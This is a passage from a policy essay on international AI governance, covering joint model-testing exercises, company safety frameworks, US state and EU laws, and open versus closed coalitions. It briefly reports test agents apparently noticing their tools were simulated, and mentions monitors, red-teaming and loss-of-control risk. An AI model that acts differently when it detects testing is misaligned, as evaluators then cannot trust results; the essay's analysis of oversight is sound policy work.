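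The third and largest exercise came out in July 2025 with a meeting in Vancouver, and every member except the United States took part. It tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for a large closed model and 23 per cent for a smaller open one.

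Those rates mix danger with incompetence, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless job or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. Some agents also appeared to notice that the tools were simulated. One invented a false identity for a social security application, as asked, and then advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly. The two automated judges did worse than in the previous exercise. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts their average disagreement with human reviewers at about 23 per cent for one and 28 per cent for the other.

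The third exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, run by the EU, Britain and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They tested two open models on 119 tasks, and each member varied different settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random worsened one model's results, but Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E and UK AISI identifies it as Model F. Software faults affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the failed tasks, so the agents may have been more capable than their scores suggest.

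The small pilot remains the most useful of the three exercises for a coalition. It gave several institutes the same task, published their scores side by side and explained why they differed. The two later exercises covered more by dividing the work among institutes, which makes it harder to tell how good any one institute is. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for exercises after these three and found none published by October 2026.

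### Comparing the institutes

Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member did in the three exercises. In the table, "ran" means an institute ran models itself, "designed" means it added something new, such as tasks, metrics or test variations, and "helped" means it only translated, graded, analysed or advised. The report on the pilot names only the pilot's three leaders.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
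|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Not named | Ran and designed | Ran and designed |
| Canada | Not named | Helped | Helped |
| European Union | Not named | Helped | Ran |
| France | Not named | Designed | Ran and designed |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran | Helped |
| Kenya | Not named | Helped | Designed |
| Singapore | Led and ran | Led and ran | Led and ran |
| South Korea | Not named | Helped | Ran and designed |
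| United Kingdom | Led and ran | Led and ran | Led and ran |
| United States | Led and ran | Helped | Absent |

The later reports may also leave out some work, but the countries' recorded contributions still vary widely. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. Canada translated prompts, graded answers and analysed results, but like Kenya it has no recorded run of a model, so national wealth doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether either country had wanted a larger role.

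The arrangement does have a drawback, which is that the people most likely to spot the automated judges' mistakes had the least control over those tools. In the third exercise, automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the Network, and Kenya's institute had no recorded role in running the automated judges.

Members' legal powers differ at least as much. Most members cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, however, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, may demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and may fine a company that refuses. The American institute has relied on consent. In 2024, CSIS quoted the institute's director as saying it had commitments from all the leading developers to work with it on tests. Those commitments are valuable only as long as the developers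 keep them. A smaller country with no frontier company and a modest market would find similar commitments harder to get.

Institutes also vary in staff and funding, and the mission statement sets no minimum for either. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly documented computing power of its own. That probably limits it more than a shortage of people would, because it has to wait for another institute to run its tests. A coalition could not infer an institute's budget, headcount or computing power from its membership in the network, so it would have to ask each applicant for the figures and set its own minimums.

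### A new name and a narrower job

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the Network's name. Britain became Network Coordinator; the United States had been the first chair. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the name change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which had to keep pace with the technology, and linked it to the public trust needed for AI adoption. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain's main task for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into detailed written guidance.

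The Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), was ready when the members met in Seoul in July 2026. It is meant for third-party evaluators, and the members planned to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers steps from choosing a benchmark to finding bugs in the code. It also recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample, a lesson from the joint exercises.

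All this can easily be read as a retreat from safety. The trade publication MLex noted the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The founders had written of minimising harm, whereas the 2026 guidance opens with trust and confident adoption and uses a company's hiring software as one of its examples. The guidance covers automated tests that already exist, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Those are the tests a government would most want before the release of a model that might help someone make a weapon. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a model was too dangerous to release.

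The other reading is that the members narrowed their work to what all ten could support. The United States did not take part in the third exercise but hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government said it took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It would be hard to get all ten governments to endorse that statement, but they can agree on practices such as keeping good evaluation logs. The Network says it may cover the missing kinds of test in later guidance.

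The second reading fits the technical work better. From the pilot onwards, the institutes had compared methods and declined to judge whether a model was safe, so the new name describes what they were already doing. But the purpose did move towards what Washington wanted, as shown by the guidance, which builds on a draft from the American institute. That change may have been necessary to keep the United States in. A coalition that requires Network membership would get a useful commitment to better measurement, but no commitment to measure the worst dangers.

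### What membership would prove

Suppose Tarvia, the invented host state with one frontier developer, faced this entry term in place of a testing law. It opens an institute with a dozen staff, who translate prompts into Tarvian, grade the answers and attend the meetings. When they ask to test the developer's next model, the company refuses, and no Tarvian law requires it to agree. Tarvia has met the entry term in full, even though the model goes on sale without any outside test.

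Membership would still show that Tarvia's government was willing to pay for an institute and now employs people who can read a test report and know whom to call in London or Singapore if a model does something alarming. The ten existing members, however, would not have to do anything new to meet the term. An outsider would have to do more, and might do everything required and still not get in, because the Network has no published way to apply. The coalition would also be letting the Network's current members decide part of its admissions, and some of them might not belong to the coalition.

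Instead of looking at membership, a coalition could look at participation and accept, for instance, only states whose institutes had run models in either of the last two joint exercises. That rule would exclude Canada, Kenya and the United States. Excluding the United States would be absurd, because the third exercise used hacking tests that the American institute had adapted and published. The record shows how the members divided the work, which doesn't establish what each could do alone.

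A better check would be to turn the pilot into an exam, in which the coalition gives an applicant's institute a model and a benchmark, has two established institutes run the same test, and compares the scores. This would cost little and show whether the applicant's staff could carry out a competent test, but not whether they could get hold of a model before its release. The first two exercises did not test this either, because Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma were all free to download.

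An exam would also make the institutes more careful about whom they showed their work to, because a mistake could lose their country a shipment of chips. Singapore's team lost nothing when it showed the others its code and logs and changed its score by 6.3 points. The coalition should therefore keep its exams separate from the Network's joint exercises, where people need to be able to admit errors.

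That leaves the promise that legal duties will follow. After two years of joint work, the Network's members have agreed on guidance for evaluators but not on any duty to test. A coalition would have to create that duty itself, perhaps by admitting a state provisionally once its institute was working and giving it three years to pass a testing law. It would also have to withhold most of the chips until the law was in force.

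## The case for holding states to their companies' safety frameworks

A coalition could base that duty on the frontier safety frameworks that most leading developers have already published, by asking each host state to make its companies follow them.

Much of the appeal is practical. Governments could start without agreeing on a list of dangerous capabilities, because the companies have published theirs. A company can revise its framework within days of learning something new, while a legislature may need a year or more to amend a statute. A developer would also struggle to call a rule unworkable if it wrote the rule itself. California's legislators reasoned similarly in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They recognised that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough,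 so the bill made reporting mandatory.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it could give a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help.

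OpenAI staff begin with automated tests, which are easy to repeat during training. If a model seems close to a threshold, they can use slower methods, such as having specialists try to get the model to help with a weapon. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and a report on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

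OpenAI went through these steps in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. One quickly picked out conversations about biology, and the other examined them more closely for dangerous content.

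A regulator could easily check most of this procedure, such as whether staff wrote the reports and whether the committee met before the release. The regulator would find it much harder to judge whether help was "meaningful" or safeguards were adequate, because the framework leaves both to the company's judgement. Outside reviewers also have doubts about how far to trust developers' tests. A state that made OpenAI follow its framework to the letter would therefore enforce a careful process, which is worth having, but it would still depend on the company to make those judgements correctly.

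### The Seoul commitments and their record

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four others, including Nvidia, joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a severe risk was intolerable without adequate safeguards, and the company would take advice from its home government on them where appropriate. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

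That last promise is stronger than anything governments accepted at Bletchley or Seoul. Companies have a mixed record of keeping the commitments. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the evaluation group METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies. xAI brought a draft to Paris and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. Google had a framework in good time, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing the model card that described its safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing, but nobody had the authority to rule on the accusation.

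Companies have continued to make safety commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. The White House task force in charge of it has since set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators, and a month later for internal controls and independent compliance committees. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, could not establish what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines.

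The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are looser still. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which works on transatlantic dialogue, ran the confidential talks that followed. One of the ten principles is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that there are no penalties and no body to check on the companies. It is also unclear who is bound, since LaCasse calls the companies signatories while the foundation calls them participants. A coalition could do little with principles like these,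 because it can hold a state to a company's promise only if the promise is specific enough for somebody to notice when the company breaks it.

### From promise to law

The European Union and three American states have given companies' safety frameworks legal force. All four regimes let developers decide much of the content of their frameworks.

| Law | What is binding | What the developer still writes | Maximum penalty |
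|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code do so through a framework and a report on each model | Its risk tiers and the level of risk it will accept | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it; summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and its use of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
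| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and comply with it; report before releasing a model | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | The same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires developers to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators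 unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They then send their framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the Act, but not for departing from the code as such.

The American laws begin with disclosure. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that "describes how" they approach ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of third parties. On a plain reading, a company could comply by describing a thin approach to all ten. But it must follow what it wrote, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. It must also send the state's emergency office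 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months, which gives the state some information about risks before a model's release.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This power could matter more than the law's current wording, because the office may be able to decide some matters now left to companies.

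Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, but does not have to test the model. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Such a report would be useful to a coalition, which would otherwise have to take a government's word that its companies were complying. However, the audits don't start until 2028, on the same day as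 the duty to have a framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

The American penalties are small. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis, and New York lowered its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales, whereas the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Under the American laws, a company that expects to lose more than $1 million by finishing its own tests has little financial reason to finish them, though bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

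California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and will probably show how effective these laws are. A complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In November the state's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, sued the company. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to affect AI governance around the world.

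### When a state answers for a private company

If OpenAI did break its framework, it might owe California money, but the United States would normally owe other countries nothing. This is the legal problem with holding states to their companies' frameworks. The general rules are in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, but for private conduct only in certain cases, such as when it directs or controls that conduct (Article 8) or later acknowledges and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

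The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran shows how the rules work. The International Court of Justice found that the militants were not acting for the Iranian state when they occupied the building in November 1979, but that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. The court treated the occupation as an act of Iran from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and declared that the hostages would stay.

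If an American developer skipped a promised test, the US government would not be responsible for the omission unless officials had ordered it or later adopted it, just as the militants' attack on the embassy was not initially attributable to Iran. Signing a joint commitment with the companies probably doesn't change this, since welcoming a company's promise doesn't mean adopting its later failure to keep it. Otherwise, the government could be at fault only if it had a duty of its own, like Iran's duty to protect the embassy.

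Such a duty is usually one of due diligence, which means that a state must make a reasonable effort to prevent harm but does not guarantee success. The closest precedent for AI is deep-seabed exploration, where private companies may look for minerals only if a state sponsors them, and the sponsor must ensure that they obey the rules and their contracts. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that "ensure" means the sponsor must pass suitable laws and enforce them. A sponsor that has done so is not liable merely because the company misbehaved. The chamber added that the standard of diligence can rise as knowledge improves and is higher for riskier activities. A state that supervised a frontier developer in 2028 as it had in 2024 would probably fail to meet that standard.

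States have occasionally accepted more than this. In the negotiations that led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but each state bears international responsibility for its "national activities" there, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Private activities need the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". A government can't escape responsibility just because a company owned the satellite, though lawyers still disagree about whether Article VI makes every private act in space an act of the state.

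The rule has not prevented every breach. In December 2017 the US communications regulator refused to approve four tiny satellites built by the American company Swarm Technologies, because it feared that others would be unable to track them. Swarm launched them a month later anyway, on an Indian rocket, and paid $900,000 to settle the regulator's investigation. The United States had a licensing system and enforced it after the launch, which is roughly what due diligence would require. But by then the satellites were in orbit, and an AI model would be just as hard to recall once its weights were on the internet.

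### A clause for frontier AI

A clause modelled on Article VI might read, in plain words:

1. Each member is responsible for making sure that companies under its authority develop and release frontier models in line with this agreement.
2. A company may release a frontier model only after a public authority has confirmed that it has published a framework, run the tests in it and put the required safeguards in place. The authority goes on supervising the company after release.
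3. If a company breaks its framework, the member must investigate, put the breach right and tell the other members within 30 days.
4. A company may change its framework, but no change can take the member's duty below the coalition's common minimum.

Even a host state with a law like California's SB 53 would need new legislation to comply, because SB 53 lets a developer publish its report at the moment of release and does not require an official to confirm anything first. The United States could not avoid responsibility by arguing that AI safety was a matter for California, because the articles on state responsibility count the organs of a territorial unit as organs of the whole state. If the federal government accepted the clause, it would have to meet any requirement that California did not.

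Suppose that Tarvia, the invented host state, joins on these terms. Its one developer promises in its framework to give an outside laboratory two weeks with each new model, but releases the next model after four days. If Tarvia's authority approved the release without asking about the laboratory, Tarvia has failed in its own duty. If the company forged the laboratory's report and the authority checked it with reasonable care, Tarvia is not in breach, provided it now investigates and acts. A stricter clause would put Tarvia in breach in both cases. That would be simpler to apply, because the coalition would not have to argue over what was reasonable, but few governments would risk losing their supply of chips over the dishonesty of a company they do not run.

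The comparison with space fails in one important respect, because companies can edit the frameworks that their state promises to enforce. The Outer Space Treaty contains rules that no company wrote and no satellite operator can relax, such as the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

### When a company lowers its own standard

Companies do change their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would deal with the problem in other ways. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following month Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to its most capable models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. In February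 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and dropped its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

Some of these changes may have been sensible. A company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and a framework that could never be loosened would keep its early mistakes. Companies also tighten their frameworks, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025 when it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. But if a state owes only what its companies promise, its international obligation shrinks whenever a company promises less, without any government deciding that it should.

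SB 53 does little to prevent this. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer whose model fails a test could apparently lower the threshold the next day, release the model the day after, and publish its justification a few weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model, and a misleading summary would be illegal. Observers might therefore well notice what had happened, but the developer would still have kept to its framework.

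Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to outside tests, fixed deadlines and numerical limits. The host state has the same incentive. Tarvia's ministers might quietly suggest that their developer remove the two-week rule before the coalition's assessors arrive, and the assessors would then find full compliance with what remained.

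The usual reply is to set a common minimum, a short list of things that every framework must contain. The EU's code takes this approach. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, but it signed the code three months later, so it must still assess harmful manipulation for the EU. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal one is substantially equivalent or stricter and includes independent audits. A coalition could apply the same test to each member's law.

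The drawback of the minimum is that governments would have to negotiate what the frameworks were supposed to spare them from negotiating. If the list of requirements grew to include compulsory outside tests and a power to stop releases, the coalition would have created a testing law indirectly. It could limit the list to the four risks in the EU's code, a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, and confirmation by a public authority before release. Companies could set their own thresholds above that floor and tighten them at any time. To loosen one, a company would have to give the authority 30 days' notice, and the change would not apply to any model it had already begun to test.

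## The case against testing as a condition of membership

Even a short list of common requirements excludes states that do not meet it. Some critics want rules that every state can join, because a dangerous model could harm people whether or not their government belonged to a coalition. The US government has instead built a coalition around the supply of chips, minerals and energy, without safety duties.

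### Ryan's objection to a closed coalition

Ryan (2026) answered Amodei's proposal within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Ryan welcomes third-party tests and a government power to block releases, but objects to building the international half of the plan around a group of democracies. A biological weapon designed with a model's help, or a model that escaped control, would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances.

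Ryan thinks a closed coalition would struggle with verification because inspectors need to see the places where risks arise, and these may not be where governments already trust each other. In Ryan's view, it would also lack legitimacy, because states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Developing countries appear once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber-defences and hospitals with little spare capacity. Ryan adds that democracies in particular damage their standing as rule-makers when they exclude the people who must live under the rules.

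The verification argument is only partly convincing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A coalition that included the United States could therefore inspect most of the hardware. The rest is mainly in China, and Ryan is right that a club of democracies has no obvious way to gain access there.

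The legitimacy argument has better support. In July 2026 all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that began by demanding a testing law would be asking many governments for something that was not their priority, and would probably have to offer them a lot in return.

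Ryan models the proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which their designers meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan acknowledges that a decade of negotiation on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement, but sees this as a reason to start early on verification for AI. Under the proposal, the UN General Assembly would open a process before the next large jump in capability, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

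However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires states that join without nuclear weapons to accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards on their nuclear material. Almost any government can join, but the terms are demanding. Ryan's precedent is therefore compatible with a testing condition, so long as every state may apply and applicants have some say in setting it. The certificate that Trager and colleagues proposed, which would be open to states of any political system, comes closer to this than Amodei's coalition does.

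### The September call

Many governments have asked for mandatory testing without proposing to exclude anyone. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister began an appeal for such testing, and 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined when they published it on 21 September 2026. One of the 22 was the president of the European Commission. A day later, when the Dutch government released the text, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

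*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It says governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. It also says UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

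The leaders addressed their demand for "mandatory" testing to companies, which makes it less firm than it sounds. They did not promise to pass testing laws themselves, and no signatory loses anything if its own developers release a model untested. Still, the text goes further than the Bletchley statement, because the leaders named compulsory testing as the goal and connected it to help for countries that have no testers of their own.

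The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the large-scale computing power, so the signatories share the remaining tenth with everyone else. The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the launch, but it could not easily have made the call binding, because none of its five permanent members had signed and any of them can veto a binding resolution. Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination in *Statement* but thought the situation required practical solutions.

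France came closer in November, when it hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) cites the September call as groundwork. It also gives the Network a possible role in making test results comparable, and commits the signatories to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Any government may still sign. But "competent national authorities" are to establish or recognise the safety standards, so Bahrain and France, which both signed, could hold developers to quite different ones.

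### The Manchester Compact

Britain, which stayed out of the September call, wants an agreement of its own. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to use the year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four guardrails, which in plain words are:

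1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

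The third guardrail is the closest to a testing condition, but it leaves out most of what a testing law would need to settle. It does not specify whether the experts would check a model before or after release, whether the developer would have to give them access, or what would happen to a model that failed. Some of this may become clearer soon, because the British institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

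Another advantage of the G20 over a new coalition is that China and the United States already belong to it, so Britain does not have to decide whether to admit China or how to persuade the United States to apply. Britain still has to get the members to agree, and it has no chips to withhold from a government that refuses.

### China's alternative

The Chinese government objects to selective coalitions on principle. After ten governments signed a US-led declaration in November 2026, China's foreign ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that states should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, which reported the ministry's response in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, added that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". The same objection would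 apply to a coalition that admitted states based on their testing laws.

The Chinese alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and would probably be based in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. They offered to help countries build their own AI and close an "intelligence gap", which suits governments whose first priority is AI capacity.

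Members' obligations are much less clear. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among policy specialists, in which speakers noted that the organisation had few high-level signatories, with none from the West and few from Africa. The speakers thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. In the same month, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models, but the invitation did not make testing a duty of membership.

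### Can an agreement open to everyone be strict?

If every state must accept a standard, the most reluctant one sets it. Suppose each state has a strictest standard that it would tolerate, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that these limits are scattered evenly and at random. With *n* states, the lowest limit will on average be

100 / (*n* + 1).

Ten states could expect to agree on a standard of about 9, and 193 states on one of about 0.5. Real governments influence one another, so the decline would be less steep, but the standard would still fall as more states joined, consistent with the link Downs and colleagues described between a regime's size and its shallowness.

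Supporters of open rules can reasonably reply that an agreement open to every state need not wait for all of them to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its safeguards still bind its members. Negotiators can also offer reluctant governments benefits in return for accepting more than they otherwise would. The second demand of the September call, which would give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation, could be one such benefit, and chips would be a larger one.

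Two states' absence from an AI coalition would matter more than that of all other states combined. The biological weapons negotiations failed when the United States walked out, and it now has authority over most of the world's frontier AI developers. It might join a strict agreement that gave it lenient terms, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. A closed coalition would have no more influence over the United States, but it could put a strict standard into practice among willing states.

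Some duties, such as reporting serious incidents or meeting when a model crosses a threshold, may be light enough for nearly everyone to accept and still be worth having. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise expected little from the UN unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models or reporting risks to the financial system. Neither would require a government to let foreigners judge its companies' unreleased models. A universal agreement on incidents could exist alongside a stricter one on testing, and it would give the stricter agreement's members a place to talk to China.

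### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Pax Silica is built around the supply chain. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). Its architect, US under secretary of state for economic affairs Jacob Helberg, said at the Hudson Institute that the government was looking for "capable partners" with unique capabilities. In other words, a country gets in because it has something the others need, such as minerals, factories, money or a port.

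Members have put their names to three texts, though not all members to all three.

| Text | Signatories | Main content | Closest approach to a safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains and investment; coordinate enforcement of policies that protect sensitive technology | "Trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity |
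| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | "Pro-innovation" regulation, joint exports, private investment | Businesses and citizens should be able to "test, deploy, and scale" trusted AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protect critical technology and infrastructure; set up five working groups | A working group on technology security and resilience |

Pax Silica's founding declaration, which appears in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, does not oblige members to test models. It lists frontier foundation models among the technologies on which members should work together, but its signatories seem to use "trustworthy" mainly to mean that the supplier is trusted. They seek networks and data centres free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", and a model from a trusted country would meet that description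 even if nobody had checked whether it could help someone make a virus.

The June *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, treats testing as a freedom that regulation should protect. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That goes slightly beyond the wording, which supports policies that "advance technological innovation" but does not rule out strict regulation. A government could sign the statement and still pass a testing law, though the US government might object.

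Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes its purpose as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that working groups will deal with innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The technology security and resilience group could take up model testing, but no report of the declaration mentions an obligation to do so.

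### Opportunity before restriction

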